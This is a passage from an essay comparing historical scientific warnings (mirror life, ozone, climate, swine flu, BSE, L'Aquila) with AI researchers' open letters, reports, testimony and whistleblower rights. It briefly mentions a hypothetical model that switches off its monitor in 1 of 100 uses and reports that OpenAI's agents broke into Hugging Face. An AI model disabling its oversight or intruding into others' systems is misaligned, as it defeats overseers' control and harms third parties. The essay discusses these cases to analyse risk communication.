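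The board shows that people without specialist training can examine a technical dispute and reach a sensible decision if they have enough time and can question both sides. Its members reached a conclusion close to the experts' own, so we can learn little from the case about what happens when a citizens' panel wants to overrule experts. Cambridge was also unusual in having two great universities and plenty of scientists willing to testify. The hearings delayed some experiments by about seven months but did not cause the disaster that many researchers had feared. The city's new rules also covered privately funded laboratories, which the NIH guidelines did not.

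### Mirror life

Biologists have recently used Berg's method again. Many biological molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed components and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would be built from the reverse of these components. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might not detect it, and the viruses that attack ordinary bacteria could not infect it. It might spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

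Chemists at Purdue University pointed this out briefly in 1992, but mirror organisms then seemed too remote to worry about. In 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met to suggest exciting projects to the US National Science Foundation, and they chose mirror bacteria. John Glass, one of the biologists, told Ornes that there was "not an immunologist or an infectious disease person in the room". Around the same time Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, began to fund Kevin Esvelt's research on biological dangers at MIT. Esvelt became alarmed, and in February 2022 he took his concerns to the Stanford microbiologist David Relman, hoping to hear that he was wrong. Relman hoped so too, and consulted other specialists. By late 2023 a larger group was trying without success to refute the hypothesis that mirror cells would threaten human existence.

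Before publishing an article in *Science* and a 299-page technical report in December 2024, members of the group briefed the White House, American research funders, the United Nations and the British and Singaporean governments, among others. In *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues wrote that most of them had begun as sceptics. They estimated that mirror life was probably at least a decade away and called their analysis "necessarily uncertain". But they could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, and they recommended that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerged that it was safe. They did not want new limits on most research into mirror molecules, some of which may work as long-lasting drugs.

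Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist in China whose group makes mirror molecules, is the most prominent dissenter. In *Should research on mirror-image molecular biology be stopped?* (2025), he supports a ban on creating dangerous organisms but thinks restricting the basic research is premature. His laboratory needed nearly four years to make one mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids, and a living cell has hundreds or thousands of different components. He adds that some sugars on the surface of a mirror bacterium might still alert the immune system. Andrew Ellington of the University of Texas also objects, in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, because he expects mirror bacteria to compete too poorly with ordinary ones to survive well.

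Zhu proposes that governments wait to regulate until somebody has assembled an ordinary self-replicating cell from biological components, because a mirror version would still be much harder to build. But people may not agree on when this has happened. Earlier in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, researchers in Minnesota built a synthetic cell that could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. The newspaper's contributors do not consider it alive, and someone eager to continue the research could say that later versions aren't alive either.

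Berg's colleagues could test their fears about recombinant DNA in stages, by measuring whether weakened bacteria survived outside the laboratory. Scientists can now test how immune cells react to mirror molecules, but they can't confirm how a mirror bacterium would behave in the wild without making one. Esvelt argues that the possible loss of humanity's entire future outweighs any economic benefit. He and his colleagues also describe how the harm would come about, and they have invited specialists to find a fault in their reasoning.

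Institutions have responded quickly. Nearly 100 researchers called for caution after meeting at Asilomar in February 2025, and UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a global moratorium. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* called for international "red lines". In July the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) barred federal funding for creating mirror organisms, in a footnote to its definition of dangerous research. The funding ban came 19 months after the warning, slightly faster than the NIH acted in the 1970s. But the policy does not yet stop privately funded work, and no binding global ban exists.

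Think Global Health's *Mirror Life* reports that, as far as its contributors know, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria has stopped. If so, scientists have again voluntarily given up an experiment. Stopping was easier because nobody was waiting to buy mirror bacteria and chemists could make the useful molecules in other ways. The scientists still disagree about mirror ribosomes, which are protein-making machines. Adamala would stop before anyone builds one, but Zhu wants them for drug discovery, so stopping there would mean giving up a possible benefit.

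### The ozone layer

Manufacturers widely used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators and spray cans because the gases did not burn, were not toxic and reacted with few other substances. In late 1973 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, studied where the gases went and found that they were so stable that nothing in the lower atmosphere would destroy them. They concluded that CFCs would drift up for decades until they reached the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine.

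A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, and the resulting compound then gives that oxygen up to another loose oxygen atom:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine is free again at the end of the reaction cycle, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Ozone absorbs most of the ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer. Molina and Rowland checked their reasoning with a specialist in stratospheric chemistry, then published it in *Nature* in June 1974. Few people outside the field noticed until September, when the two chemists presented more calculations to the American Chemical Society and told journalists that companies should stop releasing chlorofluorocarbons.

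The industry replied that this was a hypothesis. Nobody had measured any loss of ozone, and the chemistry came from laboratory experiments and computer models. Companies also suggested that volcanoes might supply more chlorine than spray cans did. DuPont, the largest producer, promised to stop making CFCs if credible evidence showed that they threatened health. The objections had some merit. In 1976 the National Academy of Sciences supported the theory but gave a wide range for the eventual loss of ozone. Its central estimate then rose to about 16% in 1979 and fell to between 2% and 4% in 1984, as chemists revised the reaction rates. A legislator who had followed these estimates could reasonably have become less worried.

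Rowland decided to campaign anyway. He testified to Congress and state legislatures, gave interviews and argued openly for a ban. He asked what use there was in developing a science that could make predictions if scientists only stood around waiting for them to come true. In Pielke's terms he was an issue advocate. In response, a trade magazine suggested that he might be working for the KGB, and for years he received few invitations to speak to chemists in industry. But his calculations were public, so other chemists could check them whatever they thought of his campaign.

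The campaign first succeeded with spray cans, where manufacturers could easily switch to other propellants or a simple pump. American consumers started to avoid spray cans, and in 1978, four years after the paper, the federal government banned most uses of CFCs in them. There was no ready alternative for refrigeration or for cleaning electronics. DuPont stopped looking for substitutes around 1980, when further regulation seemed unlikely, and world production of CFCs later began to rise again.

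In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had fallen by about 40% since the 1970s, which nobody had predicted. Molina and Rowland had been right about the cause but had underestimated the loss over Antarctica. They had expected a gradual thinning, mostly high in the stratosphere, and the models left out reactions on the surfaces of icy polar clouds that make chlorine far more destructive. American satellites had also recorded the low values, but the software had flagged them as probable errors.

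Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century and gave poorer ones more time. The negotiators did not have proof that CFCs had caused the ozone hole, though people often assume they did. The flights that provided the strongest evidence were taking place over Antarctica that month. DuPont had accepted international limits the year before, partly because it feared that America would act alone and leave its foreign competitors unregulated. It also had reason to think it could sell the replacements.

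The Montreal Protocol required its members to review the science regularly and allowed them to tighten the limits. In 1990 they agreed to eliminate CFCs, and two years later they brought the deadline forward. For AI, this flexibility is probably the most useful feature of the case. The countries did not have to agree on how bad the worst outcome could be before they signed, and the first cuts gave companies a market for substitutes, which made further cuts cheaper.

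### Climate change

Scientists warned politicians about carbon dioxide long before 1988. In 1965 a panel of advisers told President Johnson that burning fossil fuels could change the climate. In 1979 a National Academy of Sciences group led by the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the Earth by 1.5 to 4.5°C. Scientists still disagreed about whether the warming had already begun.

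James Hansen, who directed NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, told a Senate committee on 23 June 1988 that he was 99% confident that the recent warming was a real trend rather than a chance fluctuation. Washington was in a heatwave at the time, and much of the country was in drought. Hansen also made a much more controversial claim, that he could attribute the warming to the greenhouse effect with "a high degree of confidence". Newspapers often merged the two claims and reported that he was 99% sure that humans were responsible.

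A year later the journalist Richard Kerr described the reaction in the *Science* article *Hansen vs. the World on the Greenhouse Threat*. Many climatologists thought greenhouse warming was probably under way, but few thought anyone could yet tell it apart from natural variation. They complained that Hansen had left out the qualifications and might discredit the field if the next few years were cool. Some were also uneasy because he had told Congress things they were reluctant to say themselves.

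Whether Hansen or his colleagues were right depends on what one expects from a witness. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) wrote in 1990 that unambiguous detection of greenhouse warming was unlikely for at least a decade, and in 1995 that the balance of evidence suggested a human influence on climate. Hansen's conclusion was correct, but his colleagues were right that the published evidence did not yet justify so much confidence. His main projection was also too warm, partly because the Montreal Protocol later cut CFCs, which trap heat as well as destroying ozone. Following the reasoning about inductive risk, he could have said that greenhouse warming had probably begun and that waiting for certainty would be harmful. That would have supported the same policies, though it might not have made the front page of *The New York Times*, as his testimony did.

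The World Meteorological Organization and the United Nations Environment Programme founded the IPCC in November 1988, a few months after the hearing, though they had been planning it for longer. Scientists from many countries volunteer to review the published research, and governments then approve the summary line by line. The panel sets out policy options but does not recommend one, which makes it the nearest thing to a global honest broker. Government approval makes it hard for a minister to disown the findings later, but it also lets every government argue for softer wording. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* resembles the IPCC's work in some ways, but governments do not approve it line by line.

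Governments acted more slowly on climate change than they had on ozone. A 1992 treaty set no binding cuts in emissions. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol set binding cuts, but only for rich countries, and the United States never ratified it. Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, countries must submit targets but have no legal duty to meet them.

### Organised doubt and cautious assessments

One explanation for the delay is that some people worked to cause it. In their 2010 book *Merchants of Doubt*, the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway follow a small group of American physicists, including Frederick Seitz, Fred Singer and William Nierenberg, through several controversies. Seitz and Nierenberg had worked on the atomic bomb project. Seitz later helped a tobacco company distribute money for medical research, and in 1984 he helped found the George C. Marshall Institute, which later questioned the evidence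 on climate change. Singer disputed the science on both ozone depletion and climate change.

Oreskes and Conway argue that these men could succeed without winning the scientific argument, because a public that believed scientists were still divided would see no reason to accept expensive rules. A tobacco executive had written in a 1969 memo that "doubt is our product." Journalists helped by giving each side equal time, even when one side consisted of a few people who did no research on the subject. Oreskes and Conway think the physicists acted mainly because they disliked government regulation, which they associated with socialism, rather than for money.

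The documents are better evidence of what the group did than of how much it mattered. Fossil fuels provided most of the world's energy, and many governments that ignored the Marshall Institute also failed to cut emissions. Nierenberg's son Nicolas and two co-authors have also disputed part of the history, arguing that Oreskes and her colleagues misrepresented a 1983 report by a committee his father chaired. Not all doubt was organised. Most of Hansen's critics in 1989 were climatologists whose objections were sincere, and many of them accepted his conclusion when the evidence improved. To judge sceptics or people who raise an alarm, a listener can check whether they do research on the question, who pays them and whether they have ever said what would change their minds. Psychologists have since tested whether telling people how many climate scientists agree can undo the effect of organised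 doubt.

Accusations of alarmism may also have made climate scientists too cautious. In a 2013 article, Keynyn Brysse, Oreskes and two co-authors compared several past projections, mostly the IPCC's, with what later happened. They found that the assessments had tended to understate at least some of the important changes. Sea level had risen near the top of the projected range, and Arctic sea ice had shrunk faster than the models suggested. They called this "erring on the side of least drama" and attributed it to the value scientists place on restraint. Scientists look less objective when they make dramatic claims, so they ask for more evidence before making them.

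The IPCC's 2007 sea level projections show how this can happen without anyone being timid. The scientists could not model how quickly the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica might slide into the sea, so they left any future acceleration out of their range, which ended at 59 centimetres by the 2090s. They stated this in the report, but many readers took the top of the range as the worst case, even though it covered only what the scientists could calculate.

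Brysse and her co-authors examined a limited set of predictions, so their findings don't prove that scientific assessments always err in the same direction. Other choices would have given a different impression. For example, the same 2007 assessment claimed that Himalayan glaciers might vanish by 2035, a gross exaggeration that its reviewers failed to remove. Still, the pattern is a reason not to assume that a consensus report falls in the middle of expert opinion. A report limited to what all its authors can support may leave out a danger that most of them take seriously.

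### Comparing the delays

The time from warning to binding rules depends on which warning one counts from. The Kyoto Protocol came nine years after Hansen's testimony, which makes the response to climate change look faster than the response to ozone depletion, but 32 years after the warning to Johnson. The strength of the rules also matters, since the Montreal Protocol nearly eliminated CFCs, while global carbon dioxide emissions kept rising after Kyoto.

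The cost of changing course seems to explain the differences better than agreement among experts does. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had settled what caused the ozone hole, but they did much less about the climate even when nearly all climatologists agreed. Biologists could do most of their experiments in safer laboratories, and companies could sell other gases, but for decades nothing could replace fossil fuels cheaply. This pattern is plausible, but it rests on only a few cases, all of them famous. If it holds for AI, rules on how companies test their models should be much easier to get than a pause, because a company that tests more carefully still has a product to sell.

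| Warning | Years to binding rules | Expert agreement when the rules came | Substitute technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | 2, for NIH-funded research | Broad on taking precautions, divided on the size of the danger | Safer laboratories and weakened bacteria |
| Mirror life, 2024 | Under 2, for US federal funding; no global ban | Broad against creating it, divided on the danger and on earlier research | Chemical synthesis of mirror molecules |
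| Ozone, 1974 | 4 for most American spray cans, 13 for the Montreal Protocol | Broad on the theory, unsettled on the cause of the ozone hole | Ready for spray cans, in development for refrigeration |
| Climate, 1988 | 9 for the Kyoto Protocol, which bound only rich countries | Growing on the human cause, divided on how much warming to expect | No cheap general replacement for fossil fuels |

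## False alarms and false reassurances

The warnings about the atomic bomb, the ozone layer and the climate were largely right, which is partly why people still write about them. Suppose scientists issue 100 warnings and only ten are correct. If historians remember all ten but only five of the 90 mistaken ones, two thirds of the warnings they remember will be correct. Anyone who judged new warnings by that record would trust them far too much.

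Successful warnings distort the record in the opposite direction, because they can look like false alarms. In both cases, the predicted harm doesn't happen. If governments had banned CFCs soon after Molina and Rowland's paper, there might have been no ozone hole, and people might remember Rowland as the chemist who ruined an industry over a hypothesis. Later events sometimes help tell the two apart. When the NIH relaxed its rules on recombinant DNA, no new disease followed, which suggests the danger had been small from the start.

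### An attempt to count false alarms

Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, collected 88 cases that somebody had described as needless regulation. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted against the supposed danger and later evidence gave "high confidence" (at least 67%) that it did not exist. Only four cases qualified: the 1976 swine flu programme, saccharin, food irradiation and a blight of American maize. About a third of the 88 were real risks. For example, two books had dismissed acid rain as little or no threat to American forests, but a federal research programme reported in 1996 that it had harmed some high-altitude spruce and fir forests. In another third, the evidence was still unsettled.

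Hansen and Tickner's study of 88 complaints about regulation suggests that people who complain about false alarms are often wrong. They conclude from it that false alarms are rare compared with dangers that governments ignored, but their figures don't show this, because the complaints are not a sample of warnings. Their definition of a false alarm also leaves out every alarm that regulators did not act on, such as the false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, which led many parents to refuse the vaccine.

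The three main cases below cannot be used to estimate a rate of false alarms either. They are well documented because something went wrong and officials or courts investigated. Estimating a rate would require a full list of warnings, written down before anyone knew which were correct. But the cases do show how an uncertain judgement can turn into a confident public statement.

### Swine flu in 1976

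In January 1976 influenza spread through Fort Dix, an Army training camp in New Jersey, and one recruit died. Laboratory tests showed he had swine flu, a virus related to the one scientists blamed for the 1918 pandemic, which killed about half a million Americans. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), written at the request of the US health secretary, reconstructs what happened next. The virus had made 13 soldiers ill and infected perhaps 500, but investigators found no sign that it was spreading between people anywhere else.

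On 10 March a committee of experts met to advise the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC). Most members privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but they did not discuss these numbers at the meeting. Three days later David Sencer, the CDC's director, completed a memo that called a pandemic "a strong possibility". David Mathews, the health secretary, asked what the probability was, and an official told him it was unknown. That same morning Mathews wrote to the budget director that, according to projections, the virus would "kill one million Americans in 1976".

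Mathews had treated whether the virus would spread and how deadly it would be as a single question. Even Edwin Kilbourne, the expert most convinced that a pandemic was coming, expected it to be mild. If there was a 2% chance that the virus would spread and a 2% chance that it would then be as deadly as in 1918, the chance of a second 1918 was only one in 2,500. If each chance was 20%, it was one in 25. Mathews would have learned more from either figure than from "unknown".

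President Ford announced in March that the government would offer the vaccine to everyone. Vaccinations began on 1 October, and more than 40 million civilians had been vaccinated by mid-December. The pandemic never came, but doctors reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, an occasionally fatal form of paralysis, among recently vaccinated people, and the government suspended the programme on 16 December.

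*Guillain-Barre syndrome following vaccination in the National Influenza Immunization Program* (1979) counted 532 people who developed the syndrome after a recent vaccination. Some of them would have developed it anyway. The study estimated that the vaccine caused just under one case per 100,000 vaccinations, which implies about 400 cases among 40 million people. A later expert review by the National Academies also concluded that the evidence favoured a causal link in adults.

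Neustadt and Fineberg criticised the specialists for overconfidence in theories "spun from meagre evidence". They also faulted health professionals for their zeal to make their political superiors do the right thing, and for not preparing to reconsider. Their most useful criticism is that officials decided too much too early. Manufacturers grew the vaccine in hens' eggs and needed an order within about two weeks. That deadline applied to making the vaccine, but Sencer asked for a simultaneous decision to vaccinate everyone.

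One member of the committee, Russell Alexander, had asked when they would stop preparing to vaccinate everybody and stockpile the vaccine instead, but he got no answer. The CDC's staff had a serious objection to a stockpile: air travellers might spread the virus across the country before clinics could respond, and the vaccine took two weeks to work. Neustadt and Fineberg thought the government could have waited for a trigger that everyone understood, such as a second outbreak of a certain size. Waiting might have been too slow in a fast pandemic, but by October more than six months had passed without a second outbreak, so the case for it was much stronger than in March.

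Sencer and his colleague Donald Millar later defended the programme in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006), arguing that it is better to overreact than to underreact when lives are at stake. This is a good defence of making the vaccine, since even a 2% chance of a deadly pandemic may be above the threshold for a warning, but a weaker defence of continuing to vaccinate healthy people when nobody could find the disease. They also write that the CDC had deliberately played down the comparison with the 1918 pandemic. This is hard to reconcile with Sencer's memo, which gave as the second item in its list of facts that a related virus had killed 450,000 Americans in that pandemic.

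It is unclear how much the false alarm reduced trust. Neustadt and Fineberg thought the effect on the general public was small, but admitted that nobody had good information. They saw more damage among politicians. When the next administration proposed a modest flu vaccination programme, some members of a Senate subcommittee scoffed that it came "from the same folks who brought us swine flu".

### Mad cow disease

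British officials made the opposite mistake a decade later. Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, is a fatal brain disease that vets identified in British cattle in 1986. Scientists thought it would probably behave like scrapie, a similar disease of sheep that people do not seem to catch. In case they were wrong, the government banned the riskiest parts of cattle, including the brain and spinal cord, from human food in 1989. But ministers kept saying beef was safe, and in 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his young daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras.

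On 20 March 1996 the British government announced that BSE had probably spread to humans as variant CJD, a fatal brain disease. By the time Lord Phillips's inquiry published its report in October 2000, 77 people had died, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Britain Minimized ‘Mad Cow’ Illness, Report Says*.

Phillips concluded that the government "did not lie to the public", as The Irish Times' *Ministers, civil servants misled public on dangers* reports. Ministers and officials thought the risk to people was remote and were preoccupied with preventing alarm. The BSE Inquiry's *Findings and Conclusions* (2000) adds that they did not hide the growing evidence that BSE might not behave like scrapie, but they did not tell the public that transmission to humans now seemed more likely. A citizen could have read all the new evidence without knowing that the government's advisers were more worried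 than before.

The reassurance may also have made the precautions less effective. A slaughterhouse worker who kept hearing that beef was harmless had less reason to remove every piece of spinal cord. Ministers could have said, "BSE probably can't infect people, but we aren't sure, so we have banned the riskiest parts of the animal. We'll tell you if we become more worried." That statement would probably have hurt beef sales in 1990, but they would not have had to retract it in 1996.

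When the government reversed its position, the public felt betrayed, and the BSE Inquiry called confidence in official statements about risk "a further casualty of BSE". The inquiry's members made this judgement after studying the affair for more than two years, but they did not measure how far trust fell and could not say how much of the fall was due to the earlier reassurance and how much to the deaths. They recommended that expert committees not water down their assessments to avoid alarming the public, and wrote that "uncertainty can justify action", according to The Independent.

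### The L'Aquila earthquake

By early 2009, small tremors had shaken L'Aquila, a medieval town in central Italy, for months. A local technician added to the anxiety by claiming he could predict earthquakes from radon gas, a method seismologists did not accept. On 31 March, a group of experts called the Major Risks Commission met in the town to assess the danger.

Bernardo De Bernardinis, deputy head of Italy's Civil Protection Department, told a television interviewer that the tremors were a favourable sign because they were releasing energy, an idea seismologists reject. Six days after the meeting, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed 309 people and displaced 65,000, according to ANSA's *Earthquake scientists acquitted in L'Aquila ruling* (2014).

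In October 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter for negligently downplaying the risk, and sentenced each to six years in prison. Many people believe that the court punished them for failing to predict the earthquake. *Italy quake experts win appeal in 'science on trial' case* (Mackinnon, 2014) opens with that description, though its next sentence reports the finding of negligence.

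The seven were charged with assessing the risk inadequately and falsely reassuring residents, and thereby contributing to 29 of the deaths, according to the science magazine Eos. Prosecutors claimed that De Bernardinis's statements persuaded people to sleep indoors on the night of the earthquake, as Live Science's *L'Aquila Earthquake Scientists Win Manslaughter Appeal* reports. The trial judge criticised the defendants for their "conscious and uncritical" part in a "media operation" that De Bernardinis's superior had ordered, according to Physics World.

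An appeal court acquitted the six scientists on 10 November 2014. It cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years and cleared him over 16 of the 29 deaths, according to Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk* (2014). A year later Italy's Supreme Court confirmed the scientists' acquittal (INGV's *Verdict of the Supreme Court*) and upheld De Bernardinis's conviction (Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case*, 2015).

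The courts acquitted the scientists, but that doesn't mean the residents were well informed. Experts could truthfully have told them that nobody can predict an earthquake, that a large one was unlikely that week but possible, and that many old buildings in the town would not withstand it. The unsupported radon predictions were a reason to explain this carefully, but De Bernardinis responded with a reassurance that was also unsupported. Scientists have good reason to correct comforting claims made in their name, as well as alarming ones.

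### Certainty in both directions

Warnings can be as overconfident as reassurances. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that the battle to feed humanity was over, and that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s despite any emergency programme. Famines in Bangladesh and elsewhere killed far fewer people than he predicted, and the world's death rate fell as farmers adopted more productive varieties of wheat and rice. The prediction can't be defended on the grounds that the book encouraged people to act, because Ehrlich had said that action couldn't prevent the deaths. His certainty could also have done harm, since he used it to support withholding food aid from countries he considered past saving. A warning that famine was likely unless harvests grew faster would have given governments just as good a reason to invest in farming.

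An AI researcher who warns of a catastrophe should therefore give the probability of the failure and say separately how bad it would be. She should also say in advance what evidence would make her less worried, the question Alexander's colleagues did not answer. The swine flu case also supports starting with the steps that are easiest to reverse. For example, a government can prepare emergency powers over AI companies but not use them until a specified kind of accident happens.

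Someone who offers reassurance should explain how hard anyone has looked for the danger. Suppose Ruth's company repairs its model, runs 100 new trials and sees no failures. A model that switches off its monitor once in every 100 uses would have about a 37% chance of passing that test, and over a million uses it would fail about 10,000 times. The company can honestly say that it found no failures in 100 trials, but not that the model is safe. If later trials worry its researchers more, the company should tell customers, even before it has proof.

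These cases do not show whether false reassurance damages trust more than a false alarm does. BSE seems to have damaged public confidence more than swine flu did, but it also killed more people, and nobody measured trust in the same way in both countries. Even a government that cared only about its reputation could not use these cases to decide whether to err toward alarm or reassurance.

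## What happened when AI researchers warned in public

Researchers were warning about intelligent machines decades before any company sold one. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), published "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation" in *Science*. One of his examples was a draughts program that had learned to beat Arthur Samuel, the engineer who wrote it. Wiener argued that a machine may act too fast for people to interrupt it, so they should be sure they have given it the purpose they really want. Samuel replied in the same journal that a machine has no will and does only what people tell it to do.

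In 1976 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, argued in his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* that computers should never do some jobs, such as a judge's, however well they might do them. He had written ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements back into questions, and was disturbed that people confided in it. John McCarthy, who gave the field of artificial intelligence its name, called the book "moralistic and incoherent". Wiener and Weizenbaum both found readers, but they wrote as individuals and proposed no particular law, and it is hard to name a rule that either brought about. Since 2023 AI researchers have mostly warned in groups, through official reports or by leaving their jobs.

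### Open letters

In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter in which thousands of AI and robotics researchers called for a ban on autonomous weapons. In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the institute published another open letter, calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The laboratories were to use the time to write shared safety rules that outside experts could audit, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused to pause. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the field's standard textbook, and the businessman Elon Musk. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, though some early signatures were fake, including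 one in the name of Xi Jinping.

No leading laboratory announced a pause, no government imposed one, and Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, that same year. Like Szilard's plan in 1939, the proposed pause had the weakness of needing every competitor to join. Szilard had at least offered physicists a way to keep the credit for their discoveries, but a company that stopped first would only have fallen behind. Nobody had defined "more powerful than GPT-4", so a company could also have kept training new models and claimed to comply.

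Some of the sharpest criticism of the letter came from researchers who also disliked the AI companies. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, whose research the letter cited, replied that it focused on imaginary future minds and ignored people AI was already harming, such as badly paid data workers. They wanted governments to make companies disclose how they build their systems. Both groups of researchers asked for regulation, but they disagreed about its purpose.

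Two months later the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement saying that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Unlike the call for a pause, it did not propose a policy, so people who agreed on little else could sign it. Bengio signed it. So did Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, none of whom had signed the call for a pause.

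Governments did more in the following months than they had before. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to share their safety test results with the government. In November Britain hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged that AI might cause catastrophic harm. The statement on extinction may have had little to do with this, since millions of people, including politicians, had been trying ChatGPT. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

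The Future of Life Institute published another, much more drastic statement in October 2025. Its signatories wanted a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks, until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support for it. Bengio signed again, this time alongside Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, who had advised Obama and Biden. The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign.

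Eleven months later, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill with a similar aim, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), it would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until there is a federal agency to protect the public. This condition is much easier to meet than scientific agreement, because Congress could create an agency in a year.

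The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic thus signed the one statement that proposed no specific action for them to take. Only a survey can show what most researchers think. Signatures are poor evidence of this because nobody knows how many researchers read each letter and decided not to sign.

### Reports and testimony

Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the Bletchley summit. This is harder than organizing a petition, because he has to get people who disagree to publish together. He and his co-authors deal with disagreement mostly by describing it. On loss of control, for example, they wrote in the January 2025 edition that some experts thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention. They gave no overall probability and did not recommend a policy.

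A text that includes opposing views has an advantage over one that contains only what every author can support, because both the most and the least worried experts can find their views in it. But a legislator can't tell from it whether a camp includes 5% or 50% of experts, or which camp has the better arguments, so she may pick the one she already liked.

The other difficulty is speed. The 2026 edition came out in February and covered evidence from before December 2025. By July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Bengio's team had published two short updates between the editions to keep up with events, but a hundred experts reviewing one another's drafts take longer to publish than one researcher posting on social media.

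The United Nations has its own panel, whose purpose is closer to the IPCC's. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve as individuals and are supposed to write a yearly summary that informs policy without prescribing it. The Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 over US objections. That opposition is a serious handicap, since most of the leading AI companies are American and the panel can't oblige any government to act on its findings.

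When researchers testify, politicians can ask them questions, which they can't do with a report. Geoffrey Hinton, who later shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and he briefed Congress in September 2026. Bengio, Russell and Amodei testified to a Senate subcommittee in July 2023. Its leaders, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, soon proposed a licensing system for advanced AI, but Congress did not adopt it. Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that three years later the same two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on an AI bill. Researchers can apparently persuade the senators who listen to them, but those senators don't decide which bills get a vote.

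Russell has since warned in blunter terms. In AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), he compares the companies' pursuit of superintelligence to Russian roulette. With one bullet in a six-chamber revolver, the chance of dying is about 17%. That is between the 10% that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave as his minimum for human extinction and the 25% that Amodei gave for AI's future going "really, really badly". But Amodei's phrase could include outcomes that people survive, so these may not be probabilities of the same event.

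### The right to warn

Researchers inside the companies see things that Russell can't, and they can lose a great deal by talking about them. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, which put at risk nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). OpenAI backed down after journalists reported on the agreements.

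That June, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six of them did not give their names. They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

- A company should not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism of its risks, or punish critics by taking away money they have already earned.
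- It should give staff an anonymous way to report such concerns to its board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation.
- It should let current and former staff discuss the risks publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets.
- It should not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The last request is the hardest for a company to accept, because somebody has to judge whether the other channels have failed, and an angry employee may judge too soon. But without it, a company could satisfy the second request by setting up a hotline that nobody answers. The signatories accepted that staff should first use a proper internal process where one exists, the same order that made sense for Ruth, the hypothetical safety tester.

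The signatories also complained that ordinary whistleblower laws did little to protect them, because those laws cover people who report violations of the law, and much of what worries AI researchers is legal. Sayidali and colleagues give the attack on Hugging Face as an example. It is unclear whether the law would have protected an OpenAI employee who foresaw the attack and told the government. US law protects government employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to the public even if nobody has broken a law, but that rule doesn't cover most employees of private companies.

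California's SB 53, in force since the start of 2026, protects employees who disclose a safety risk only if the risk is catastrophic, meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. Ruth's four failures in 50 trials would be very weak evidence of a risk on that scale, so she could not count on the law's protection. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, adds that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The European Union's whistleblower rules now extend to the AI Act, but they too are limited, because they cover only people who report breaches of it.

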